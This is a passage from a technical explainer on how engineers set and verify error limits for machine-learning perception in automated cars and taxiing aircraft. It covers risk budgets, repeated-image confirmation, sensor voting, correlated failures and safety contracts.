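or one in 20,000 hours. They consider 10 to 100 times the safety of a human driver a good target, and a tenfold improvement would allow only one severe miss in 200,000 hours. The paper prints the average share as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range, but its results use the correct 0.199.

This calculation attributes the entire accident rate to missed vehicles ahead. If that hazard were allotted only a tenth of the total risk budget, the permitted rate would also fall to a tenth. The calculation leaves out false alarms because, in the motorway data, they would have to trigger hard braking for more than a second to cause a severe collision. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm causes one only if the following car is less than 20 m behind. Leaving out false alarms is therefore reasonable for this traffic, but not as a general rule.

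Oboril and colleagues also worked in the other direction, calculating a collision rate from a detector's errors. They tested PointPillars, an academic detector that uses only lidar, on 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. It made three severe misses lasting 17 images in total, or about 12 missed images per hour (the paper mistakenly prints "per second"). Multiplying by 0.199 gives a severe collision roughly every 0.4 hours. The detector found only about 90% of objects, and the researchers assumed the worst case, in which every missed vehicle was stationary and the car was driving at the speed limit. This 2022 test illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the systems in cars today, which can combine several kinds of sensor.

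The result also depends heavily on what counts as one error. Counting the three misses instead of the 17 images would give one collision every 2.3 hours, an interval almost six times as long. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every image as a new situation and do not account for how long each miss lasts.

Another difficulty is that the definition of a safety-relevant miss already includes part of the dangerous situation, because a miss counts only if the car is already closer than the required distance. Multiplying the rate of such misses by 0.199 could therefore lower the risk estimate twice for the same reason. The lidar test partly avoids this because, under its worst-case assumptions, it includes misses that would be severe if the situation were dangerous. A developer who uses the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ has to count misses in the same way.

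### When errors and danger coincide

The multiplication is correct only if errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Suppose instead that 60% of severe misses happen in the 20% of driving time that is dangerous. The detector then makes them six times as often in dangerous situations as in the rest of the drive. The permitted rate becomes

10⁻⁵ / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

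a third of the earlier figure.

Such a connection is plausible. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that rain or snow is more likely to obscure the view when the road is slippery, so the detector works less well when the car needs more distance to stop. Speed can also affect both factors, as it does in BMW's example of the blocked lane. Oboril and colleagues reply that this does not matter as long as the sensors reach beyond the required distance, and that an automated car should never drive faster than its sensors allow. This rule is sound for speed but does not cover weather.

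The share of dangerous time is uncertain too. Oboril and colleagues cite another study of motorway driving in which situations relevant to misses made up about 45% of the time. With that share, the permitted rate would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Oboril and colleagues also found that the distribution of speeds in highD still changed considerably with each recording they added, so 150 hours were not enough to represent German motorways. The recorded drivers were all human, and an automated car that keeps a longer distance might spend less time in danger.

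Developers can avoid the independence assumption by measuring errors only in dangerous situations:

accident rate = P(dangerous situation) × error rate in dangerous situations

This holds whether or not the two are connected. The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ then applies to each hour of dangerous driving, and misses at other times do not count towards it. However, developers need enough test data from those situations.

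### Limiting only hazardous errors

Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo and the car supplier DENSO, build a safety-case argument on this principle. They leave harmless errors out altogether. For each hazard, they describe a driving scenario and the sequences of errors that could cause a crash in it. The probability of a crash from that hazard is then at most the product of three upper limits:

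P(crash | scenario and errors) × P(errors | scenario) × P(scenario)

The vertical bar means "given". Adding up the hazards, with an allowance for any the analysis missed, gives a limit for the whole component, which they treat as a risk budget. They suggest basing the allowance on an American list of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. That leaves 0.6%, assuming automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers.

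The analysis covers one hazard, a stopped car ahead of a vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h. The detector is again PointPillars, and it processes ten images a second. The tracking software keeps a detected car in memory until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive images. Simulations and physical calculations show that braking must then be interrupted for at least another 0.48 seconds, or five images, to make a crash possible. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during an approach that lasts up to 55 images, and any other errors in those images are irrelevant.

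On test images with a car ahead, the detector missed it in 5.2% of ordinary scenes and 4.5% of crowded ones. Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, which raises the figures to 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses in successive images are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 images is

Σ C(55, l) · pˡ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to 55,

where p is the miss rate per image and C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l images out of 55. This gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the limit is about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

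Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of this limit, although they make up only about 4% of the total. The detector's measured miss rate was lower in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones, but the test set contained only 67 crowded images, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones. The smaller sample gives a much wider margin of error, which raises the limit. Testing more crowded images might lower the limit considerably without any change to the detector.

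The final result is a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per image, or per tenth of a second. Salay and colleagues assume an intersection every 500 m with a stopped car at each one, which means 80 such approaches an hour at 40 km/h. Under these assumptions, the limit corresponds to one crash in about 125 hours of driving. The real rate should be lower, since many intersections are clear and not every sequence of 14 misses ends in a crash. The example shows how to construct the argument, but it does not establish that this detector is safe enough.

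The calculation again assumes independence, this time between images. Salay and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 had a shape that the detector never recognised, the probability of a hazardous sequence would be at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the calculated limit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) nevertheless applies the approach from *The missing link*, with the same requirement of nine plus five misses, to a monitor that checks a defined region of the image for hazardous misses.

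### Metrics based on the planner's response

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision, a score that combines misses and false alarms over all objects within a certain range. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises this score for ignoring safety-relevant information such as an object's type and speed.

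One alternative is to run the planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much the two plans differ. Pham Cong and Ho trace this metric, called PKL, to a 2020 paper by Philion and colleagues. Errors that do not change the plan do not affect the score. But the score depends on the planner. Pham Cong and Ho found that the same change in detections can help one planner and harm another.

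*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) measures an object's relevance by adding it alone to an empty scene and calculating how much the planned path changes. Deleting the object from the full scene would fail when two objects each force the car to stop, because the car would still stop for the other one.

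Pham Cong and colleagues extend the idea to objects that the detector has missed. They place a hypothetical object at many positions around the car and record where it would change the planner's action. For the braking controller, these positions form a short corridor ahead. They then re-examine at high resolution only the part of the image that shows this corridor and the detections that justify the current action. This reproduced the braking decision of full high-resolution detection in about 98% of images using about a quarter of the pixels, so most of the image had little influence on this simple controller's decision.

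*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the planner with a calculation of how much effort an error would demand. For a missed object, the measure is the hardest braking the car would need at any moment while the object remains undetected. For a false alarm, it is the total speed the car would lose. In one recording, a non-existent vehicle remained in the detections for 19 seconds. The car would never have needed to brake harder than a moderate 1.6 m/s², but it would have lost 26 km/h in total.

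On nuScenes and another public dataset, 65–93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for critical errors. Many of the remaining errors were probably harmless too, because the method checks whether a collision is physically possible but ignores lanes and road boundaries. It therefore includes vehicles on the opposite side of the road. About 90% of the "critical" missed cars on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. For one detector, 919 of 3,865 missed cars counted as critical. If 90% of those were also outside the path, only about 2% of the detector's missed cars were both critical and in the path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding errors worth investigating, not for safety certification.

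### How well these metrics predict collisions

Cases in which a conventional score misleads are easy to find. *EPSM* (2025) describes a car approaching an intersection while its detector misses a vehicle on a collision course from the left. As the two get closer, the paper's proposed safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. One chosen scenario illustrates the problem but cannot show that the new score predicts collisions in general.

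Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, provide better evidence. Their metric distinguishes between errors that conventional scores treat alike. If a detector places a truck 1 m too far away, the car may brake too late, whereas placing it 1 m too near usually costs only some comfort. In an earlier study, they compared the scores of detectors with the collision rates of simulated cars that used them:

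| Metric | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.806 |
| nuScenes detection score combined with the safety metric | 0.925 |

Based on the squared correlations, average precision accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates, and the combined metric accounts for about 86%. This is a substantial improvement, but the same team designed and tested the combined metric.

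Liao and colleagues also trained a driving model to give more weight to the near side of objects. On recorded drives, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. Its conventional detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so choosing a version by that score would have meant choosing the one with more collisions.

A high correlation helps developers rank detectors but is not enough to predict how many collisions to expect at a given score. Liao and colleagues try to convert detection scores into collision numbers for cars that also receive data from roadside sensors. They estimate that the better detection would cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. The estimate relies on an assumed correlation and a linear relationship, which they acknowledge are strong assumptions. If the intersection started with only 1.44 collisions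 a year, the same formula would predict zero.

Tests on recorded drives are also limited because other road users cannot react to what the car does, and the car cannot recover from its own mistakes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares scores from such tests with results from interactive simulation for eight planners. The overall scores agree well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The collision part of the recorded-drive score has a correlation of only 0.45 with overall driving performance in simulation, which could easily be chance with so few planners. The comparison covers planners, and its simulation score also penalises slow driving, so it does not directly test whether detection metrics predict crashes. The result is still a reason for caution about collision rates from recorded drives, including those of Liao and colleagues.

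Better perception can lead to a worse decision. In one of Pham Cong and Ho's examples, the detector finds a bus at higher resolution that it had missed at lower resolution. The bus is beside the car's path, but the system places it in the path, and the car brakes hard for no reason. Across several datasets and planners, 34–62% of the changes that affected the decision score made it worse. On nuScenes, measures of detection quality and the decision score moved in opposite directions in 25–51% of the images where both changed. An isolated miss can therefore be harmless, or even prevent a mistake elsewhere in the system.

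Crashes are rare even in simulation, so it takes many simulated drives to establish which AI errors lead to accidents. When Pham Cong and colleagues tested four versions of their perception system in 465 simulated drives each, preventable collisions occurred in 0.4–1.7% of the drives, or between two and eight per version. The version using their own method had the fewest collisions, but they present the results as evidence about braking, not about driving safety. A developer can use such metrics to decide which errors to fix first. To set a permitted error rate, the developer still needs to know how often those errors occur in situations where they can cause a crash.

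## How repeated images and redundant sensors absorb single errors

A vehicle usually captures many images of an object before it has to act, and it may carry several kinds of sensor, so engineers can make the system act only when enough images or sensors agree. A warning system built this way can miss fewer than one sign in 5,000 even if its detector misses one image in ten. The actual gain depends on whether the errors are independent.

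### Six detections in twelve images

In Pai's example of a taxiing aircraft, the fault tree allows the AI component to miss a "No Entry" sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The component confirms the sign if it detects it in any six of twelve images, so it fails only if it misses the sign in at least seven.

The aircraft has little time to collect more images. It taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), and the network does not have to detect signs more than 85 m away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 m in that time and another 20 m while braking. That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to collect all twelve images.

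Pai treats each image as a separate random trial with the same miss probability p, as Salay and colleagues do for the stopped car. The probability that the component fails to confirm the sign is then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12.

There are 792 ways to choose seven images out of twelve, so with p = 0.1, exactly seven misses have a probability of

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

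Adding the cases with eight or more misses raises this to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. A miss rate of 12.4% just reaches the limit. Pai therefore sets 12.4% as the highest acceptable true miss rate for the network. Nobody can measure the true rate exactly, so Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% in tests.

| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
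| 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12.4% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 50% | 0.39 |

Because seven misses have to coincide to cause a failure, halving the miss rate from 10% to 5% makes failure a hundred times less likely. This steep drop also makes strict limits look easy to meet. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar detector in two roles. If it only informs the pilot, its failures have minor effects, as in Pai's example. If its output helps to control an autonomous aircraft, the developers must follow a much more rigorous process. Suppose the limit for the autonomous aircraft were a thousand times stricter than Pai's. By the formula, the network's miss rate per image would only have to fall from 12.4% to 4.4%. Such a large safety gain from such a small improvement deserves suspicion, and it depends entirely on the assumption that each image is an independent trial.

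Requiring more detections for confirmation reduces false alarms but also lowers the miss rate the component can tolerate. It could tolerate a miss rate of about 17% per image if it needed five detections, but only about 8% if it needed seven. With a threshold of six, a network that wrongly reports a sign in 1% of images would produce a false confirmation less than once in a billion sequences, again assuming independence. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

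Pai also limits the share of misses in a sequence of twelve images to 18.7%, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve. Three misses, or 25%, exceed this limit, although the component can confirm a sign after six. If a network misses exactly the permitted 10% of images at random, about one sequence in nine contains three or more misses. Engineers who applied the limit to every sequence would therefore reject a network that meets the 10% requirement, so the limit is more useful as a prompt to investigate.

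### Why the images are not independent

The aircraft moves only about 1.6 m between images, so the camera records nearly the same scene twelve times. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. The network has no memory of earlier images, so similar images tend to produce the same mistake. Pai accepts that the images are correlated and that the independence assumption does not hold.

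An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that low sun affects 1% of signs and that the network misses half of all images of them. If its overall miss rate is still 10%, it must miss about 9.6% of the images of the other signs. To keep the calculation simple, assume that misses are independent within each group. The probability of missing a sign is then

0.01 × 0.387 + 0.99 × 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³.

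This is roughly one sign in 250, or about 20 times the limit, although the network still meets the 10% requirement. About 99% of the failures occur at signs in low sun. The component would reach its limit even if low sun affected only four signs in 10,000.

Dependence between errors can also help. A network that missed every third image would have a miss rate of 33%, but it would find every sign in eight of the twelve images and never fail. The 10% requirement is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the limit per sign. In practice, errors are much more likely to cluster than to spread out this evenly, because glare, distance and an unusual appearance all affect consecutive images.

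It is uncertain how far a vehicle must travel before the next image counts as new evidence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses the working assumption, not presented as a measurement, that images taken less than 1 m apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 m. If this also held for the aircraft, twelve images spread over 19 m would provide closer to two independent views than twelve.

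*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) offers indirect evidence that misses persist. It describes a monitor that uses a lidar detector's internal signals to predict whether the detector is missing at least one road user ahead. On nuScenes, the monitor scored 0.692 at distinguishing images with a miss from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still scored 0.687 when predicting misses 1.5 seconds ahead, so whatever it detects seems to last longer than the aircraft's entire sequence of images. Yatbaz and colleagues mention persistent errors as a possible reason. However, the monitor is not very accurate, and a crowded scene could also cause the detector to miss a different object each time.

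*Following the Flow* (2026) compares methods for detecting small objects with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of ordinary pictures. The older methods often detected a target in short bursts, separated by periods with few detections. This is direct evidence of clustering for individual objects, although the sensor and task differ from sign detection.

Changing the confirmation rule does not remove the problem. The tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* drops a stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. It handles scattered misses very well because a single detection restarts the count, but it gives little protection if the detector does not recognise the car at all.

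Pai defends using the formula by arguing that it sets the requirements but is not used to verify them. Developers must test the finished component on realistic, correlated image sequences, and it must meet all the requirements, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The network in low sun would fail that test, so the defence holds if developers actually run it. Pai also argues that the derived requirements meet the safety objective "by construction" and that random errors represent the tolerable worst case. That is true only within the model. The low-sun example meets the requirement for individual images but exceeds the limit for signs, so a developer who tested only individual images could approve an unsafe component.

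The 10% figure is still useful early in development, when engineers need a target before they have a complete component to test. They can make it safer by applying it separately to difficult conditions. In the example, a network that also missed no more than 10% of images in low sun would meet the limit, as long as no other hidden group of signs had a much higher miss rate.

### Voting among radar, camera and lidar

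Several sensors can provide more varied evidence than repeated images from one camera. In the design that Werling and colleagues describe for the partially blocked lane, radar, camera and lidar track objects separately. Software in each of these three channels checks whether an object in the car's lane is closer than a safe distance and, if so, requests emergency braking. The car brakes if at least two channels request it. One faulty channel therefore cannot prevent the car from braking or make it brake for no reason.

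Werling and colleagues calculate the benefit for a car that has to stop for a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors fail to detect the pedestrian in time 0, 1 and 2 times. A sensor with no failures in 1,000 encounters may still fail in the next one, so they add one failure and two encounters to each count. The estimated failure probabilities are then 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with probability

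p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The last term corrects for the case in which all three sensors fail, which the first three terms count three times. The result is about one failure in 91,000 encounters, compared with one in 1,002 for the best single sensor.

Other voting rules would shift the balance towards either misses or false alarms. The table uses the same three failure probabilities and assumes, for illustration, that each sensor has a one-in-1,000 chance of raising a false alarm in a given situation. Both columns assume independent errors.

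| The car brakes if | Probability of missing the pedestrian | Probability of braking for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| any one sensor requests it | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| two of the three request it | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| all three request it | 6.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

Braking whenever any sensor detects something would almost eliminate misses, but the car would brake for no reason a thousand times as often as with the vote. Requiring all three sensors to agree would make misses more likely than with any one sensor alone.

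The vote also handles detections that come too late. Suppose the radar detects an obstacle at 60 m, the lidar at 50 m and the camera at 35 m, all within the safe distance. The car starts braking at the middle value, 50 m, when the second request comes, so the later camera detection has no effect. Werling and colleagues use these distances in their simulation rather than a simple pass or fail, since a late detection may still allow the car to slow down considerably before a collision.

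The blocked-lane example uses the same counts, this time as the result of 1,000 staged encounters on a test track. The vote's failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is about 22 times the budget of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Three equally good, independent sensors would meet the budget if each failed no more than about once in 2,450 encounters. That target is still demanding, but it is about 800 times less strict than the limit for the whole system.

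The production car's architecture is slightly more complicated. A comfort channel combines the data from all the sensors and handles normal driving. If two or more of the separate sensor checks find that the car is violating a safety constraint, the system switches to a safe fallback manoeuvre. Keeping the checks separate matters because a single network that takes data from three sensors is only one component, and a mistake in it can cancel the benefit of having three sensors.

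### How shared causes take over

Werling and colleagues give an example in which sensor errors are not independent. Radar and lidar software sometimes has difficulty distinguishing a stationary object, such as the vehicle in the blocked lane, from the background, so both sensors are more likely to miss it at the same time. Two missed detections defeat the vote, even if the camera works perfectly.

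Suppose each of three sensors fails in two out of 1,000 encounters. A certain share of these failures has a cause that affects all three sensors together, and the rest are independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Vote fails from the common cause | Vote fails from separate failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
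| 5% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

If just 1% of sensor failures share a common cause, that cause accounts for most of the risk that the vote fails. If 5% do, the vote fails about nine times as often as it would with independent sensors. Halving each sensor's independent failures would then reduce the vote's failure rate by only about 7%, so engineers would gain far more by finding the common cause.

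They are unlikely to find it by accident. In the 1% case, the common cause makes the vote fail once in 50,000 encounters, so a test with 1,000 encounters would have about a 98% chance of missing it. The results would then look the same as for three independent sensors.

Gottschalk and colleagues express the effect in terms of correlation. For two redundant detectors with the same small failure probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

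ρp + p²,

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the detectors always fail together. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, both fail with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is eleven times the value for independent detectors. However good the detectors become, a correlation of 0.01 means that the pair can never be more than 100 times as reliable as one of them.

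Software and calibration faults can also defeat redundancy, as can bad weather and difficult objects. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in cameras, radar and lidar, finds that redundancy works reasonably well when a condition affects only one sensor, such as sunlight blinding a camera while the radar continues to measure distance. Redundancy can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them. A calibration fault can also shift the position of objects while every sensor still appears healthy.

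In BMW's example, the channels rely on estimates of where the car's own lane is and how fast the car is moving. For simplicity, Werling and colleagues leave out errors in both estimates. If the channels share an estimate, one error in it could affect all of them. For instance, three correct detections of an obstacle do not help if the system places the obstacle in the next lane.

### Measured overlap between camera and lidar

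Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often a camera and a lidar miss the same object. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings and checked 187,544 labelled objects. The last column of the table gives the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both would miss an object if their misses were independent.

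| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Both detectors missed the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. Distance explains part of this overlap, since both sensors work less well on faraway objects, but the excess remains within each distance range. It is proportionally largest within 10 m, where joint misses were 1.8 times as frequent as expected.

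The second sensor still helps considerably. Within 10 m, the lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed. The sensors also have different weaknesses. The share of objects that only the camera detector found was 16.8% for traffic cones but 2.9% for trucks. A system that accepted a detection from either sensor would miss 5.2% of nearby objects, compared with 15.6% for lidar alone, but it would also accept both sensors' false alarms.

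These miss rates are not the failure rates of a production car, because Cao and colleagues count each labelled object in each image separately, including distant ones that may not affect the car, and treat a badly placed detection as a miss. Their data also do not show how much of the overlap comes from weather or lighting. The figures show that camera and lidar errors are not independent, but they do not give a correlation that engineers could insert directly into BMW's calculation.

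Correlation between sensor failures multiplies joint failures by a larger factor when failures are rare. For objects within 10 m, the table implies a correlation of about 0.16 between camera and lidar misses. At the measured miss rates, this less than doubles the number of joint misses compared with independent sensors. With the same correlation, two sensors that each failed in one encounter out of 1,000 would both fail about 160 times as often as independent sensors. Nobody knows whether rare failures of good sensors are as strongly correlated as the frequent misses of these research detectors, but a modest overlap in a benchmark does not justify assuming independence at one failure in 1,000.

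### Measured overlap between models

Running several models on the same camera image is cheaper than adding sensors, but any flaw in the image is shared by all the models. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested this with seven detectors in a driving simulator. They counted missed objects, false alarms and wrong labels as errors.

Two closely related detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, made the same error in 14.5% of cases. Two detectors with different designs, FCOS and SSD, did so in 7.1%. Given each detector's error rate, independent errors would have coincided in at most about 4% of cases for either pair. Using different designs therefore removed much of the overlap but did not make the errors independent.

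Each additional model helped less. One model was wrong in 19.4% of cases, two were both wrong in 9.6%, and five different models were all wrong in 4.4%. If each of the five had an independent 19.4% error rate, all five would have been wrong in only about 0.03% of cases. Running one model on images from five cameras, placed up to 60 cm to either side of the centre, was less effective than using five models, with all five results wrong in 9.7% of cases.

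Even when one model is right, the system still has to choose that model's answer. Nagao and Machida combined the models by accepting any object that at least half of them detected. Four models reached an average precision of 0.609, slightly above the 0.588 of the best single model. Adding a fifth, weaker model reduced the score to 0.559, partly because three models had to agree instead of two. These results come from one simulated town, but they show that adding another model to the vote can make a system worse.

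The pattern is similar outside driving. *FailBench* (2026) tests 13 models that judge from images whether a robot has completed its task. Voting improved the score only slightly, from 0.76 for the best model alone to 0.78 for a majority vote of the best three. A larger gain seemed possible because, on average, two models shared only 28% of the cases that either of them got wrong.

An older experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues helps to explain which differences between models matter. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple photographs, varying the design, training data and random starting values. The correlation between the networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Using separate training data lowered it most, from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, while the small design changes tested made almost no difference. Giving the networks different views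 of three-dimensional digits lowered the correlation further, but not enough to make the errors independent.

Training the networks specifically to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate, so low correlation alone is a poor goal. These were small academic tasks, and the networks made far more errors than a safety system could accept, so the exact correlations do not apply to cars. However, Werling and colleagues at BMW train the radar, camera and lidar channels on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely, and the effect of separate training data supports this choice.

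### Including dependence in the calculation

If engineers know a common cause, they can split the test data by it and estimate the failure probabilities separately, as Werling and colleagues recommend. Suppose again that each sensor fails in two out of 1,000 encounters on average, but that heavy rain raises this to 5% in one encounter out of 100. In other weather, each sensor then fails in about 0.15% of encounters. If the sensors fail independently within each type of weather, the vote fails with a probability of 7.3 × 10⁻³ in heavy rain and 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ otherwise. The weighted average is

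0.01 × 7.3 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵,

almost seven times the result for independent sensors with the same average failure rate. Heavy rain causes more than 90% of these failures. The engineers now know where to act, for example by having the car slow down or hand over to the driver when it detects heavy rain.

Werling and colleagues do this for many factors at once. They base their simulation of each traffic situation on a network of causes and effects, such as the influence of speed on the detection distance of all three sensors. They advise keeping even a weak factor in the model if it affects several sensors, because it could impair the vote more than a strong factor that affects only one.

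Their first simulation of the blocked lane shows why this is necessary. Severe or worse injuries occurred in 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. If two or more sensors fail completely in only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, such failures can account for at most a fifth of these injuries. In the other cases, the car must have braked too late. High speed is a common cause that delays detection by all three sensors at once, so the vote cannot compensate for it.

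The method covers only the causes that engineers have identified. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that other models of dependent failures exist, but say the strength of the dependence is hard to estimate from rare events. They still see a major advantage in testing the sensors separately, because if the sensors fail independently, 1,000 encounters support an estimate that would otherwise require about 100,000.

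Gottschalk and colleagues argue that developers need further evidence to claim this saving. They calculate that proving that two redundant detectors' errors are sufficiently uncorrelated takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. Their calculation assumes that developers rely on statistics alone. BMW's engineers also have physical reasons to expect different failures, since radar, camera and lidar measure different things, and they can stage difficult situations on a test track. These arguments justify giving redundancy some credit, but not the full factor of 100. To claim more, a developer needs joint test results that show how often the sensors fail in the same encounter.

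## Setting the permitted size and share of errors

However much protection redundancy provides, the developers of a component still need a limit to work to. For an output such as a distance, that limit has two parts, because errors can be too large and they can be too frequent:

P(|error| > ε) ≤ δ, within the operating domain.

ε (epsilon) is the error limit for a single input, and δ (delta) is the largest share of inputs on which the error may exceed that limit. If a pedestrian detector's distance estimate must be within 1 m of the true distance in at least 99% of detections, ε is 1 m and δ is 0.01. For a yes-or-no output, such as whether a stop sign is present, errors don't vary in size, so only δ needs to be set.

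### Safety contracts

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses such limits as a safety contract. The contract lists assumptions about the input and its surroundings, and guarantees that the output must fulfil whenever the assumptions hold:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A(i) means that input i satisfies the assumptions, M(i) is the system's output for that input, and G is the guarantee. For a distance estimator, the assumptions might be daylight and a vehicle less than 80 m away, and the guarantee might be that the error is at most 2 m. The value of ε is therefore part of the guarantee.

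Nobody can prove that a trained model fulfils its guarantee for every possible input, so Burton replaces the contract with a weaker condition:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the output fulfils the guarantee. It equals 1 − δ.

Burton gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a superficial requirement. To turn it into a guarantee, engineers have to define who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the detector must find them, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. A guarantee can also cover the component's confidence scores, so that about 80% of the objects detected with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct detections. Different hazards may need different guarantees, so the same detector can have one limit for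 misses and another for false alarms.

An error on an input that does not satisfy the contract's assumptions does not violate the contract, however dangerous the error is, so a developer could meet almost any limit by excluding enough difficult inputs. The vehicle therefore has to detect when the assumptions no longer hold. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, software can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the detector, and the vehicle can then switch to a safe state.

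### Different limits for overestimates and underestimates

The value of ε comes from physical margins, such as the space a car has left when it stops. The value of δ comes from the risk budget. Both can depend on the direction of the error.

The stopped car described by Salay and colleagues provides realistic margins. Their vehicle approaches at up to 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), brakes comfortably at 2.01 m/s² and should stop 4 m behind the stopped car. Braking from top speed takes

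11.1² / (2 × 2.01) ≈ 30.7 m,

so the vehicle has to start braking 34.7 m away. The limits that follow are invented for illustration.

If the detector overestimates the distance by 3 m throughout the approach, the vehicle brakes 3 m too late and stops with 1 m to spare. With a 4 m error, it touches the car ahead. Engineers also need part of this 4 m margin for errors in the measured speed and for delays in the brakes. If they reserve 2 m, the limit for overestimates is ε = 2 m.

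An underestimate makes the vehicle brake too hard, which endangers anyone following closely. If the estimate is suddenly 6 m too short when braking should begin, the vehicle seems to have only 24.7 m to stop, so it brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the engineers decide that a following driver can cope with this braking but nothing harder, the limit for underestimates at this distance is ε = 6 m. Closer to the stopped car, the same error would cause much harder braking, so the limit has to shrink in proportion to the remaining braking distance, staying at about a fifth of it.

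These margins also depend on how long an error lasts. The 2 m limit is for errors that persist. Emergency braking at up to 2.86 m/s² stops the vehicle from top speed in 21.6 m, so it could tolerate an initial overestimate of 13 m if the detector corrected the error in time.

To calculate δ, suppose the vehicle makes 20 such approaches an hour and each type of error has a budget of 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour:

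δ = budget / (approaches per hour × P(collision) × P(severe injury))

The collision probability applies once the error has exceeded ε.

| | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hitting the stopped car | Being hit from behind |
| ε when braking begins | 2 m | 6 m |
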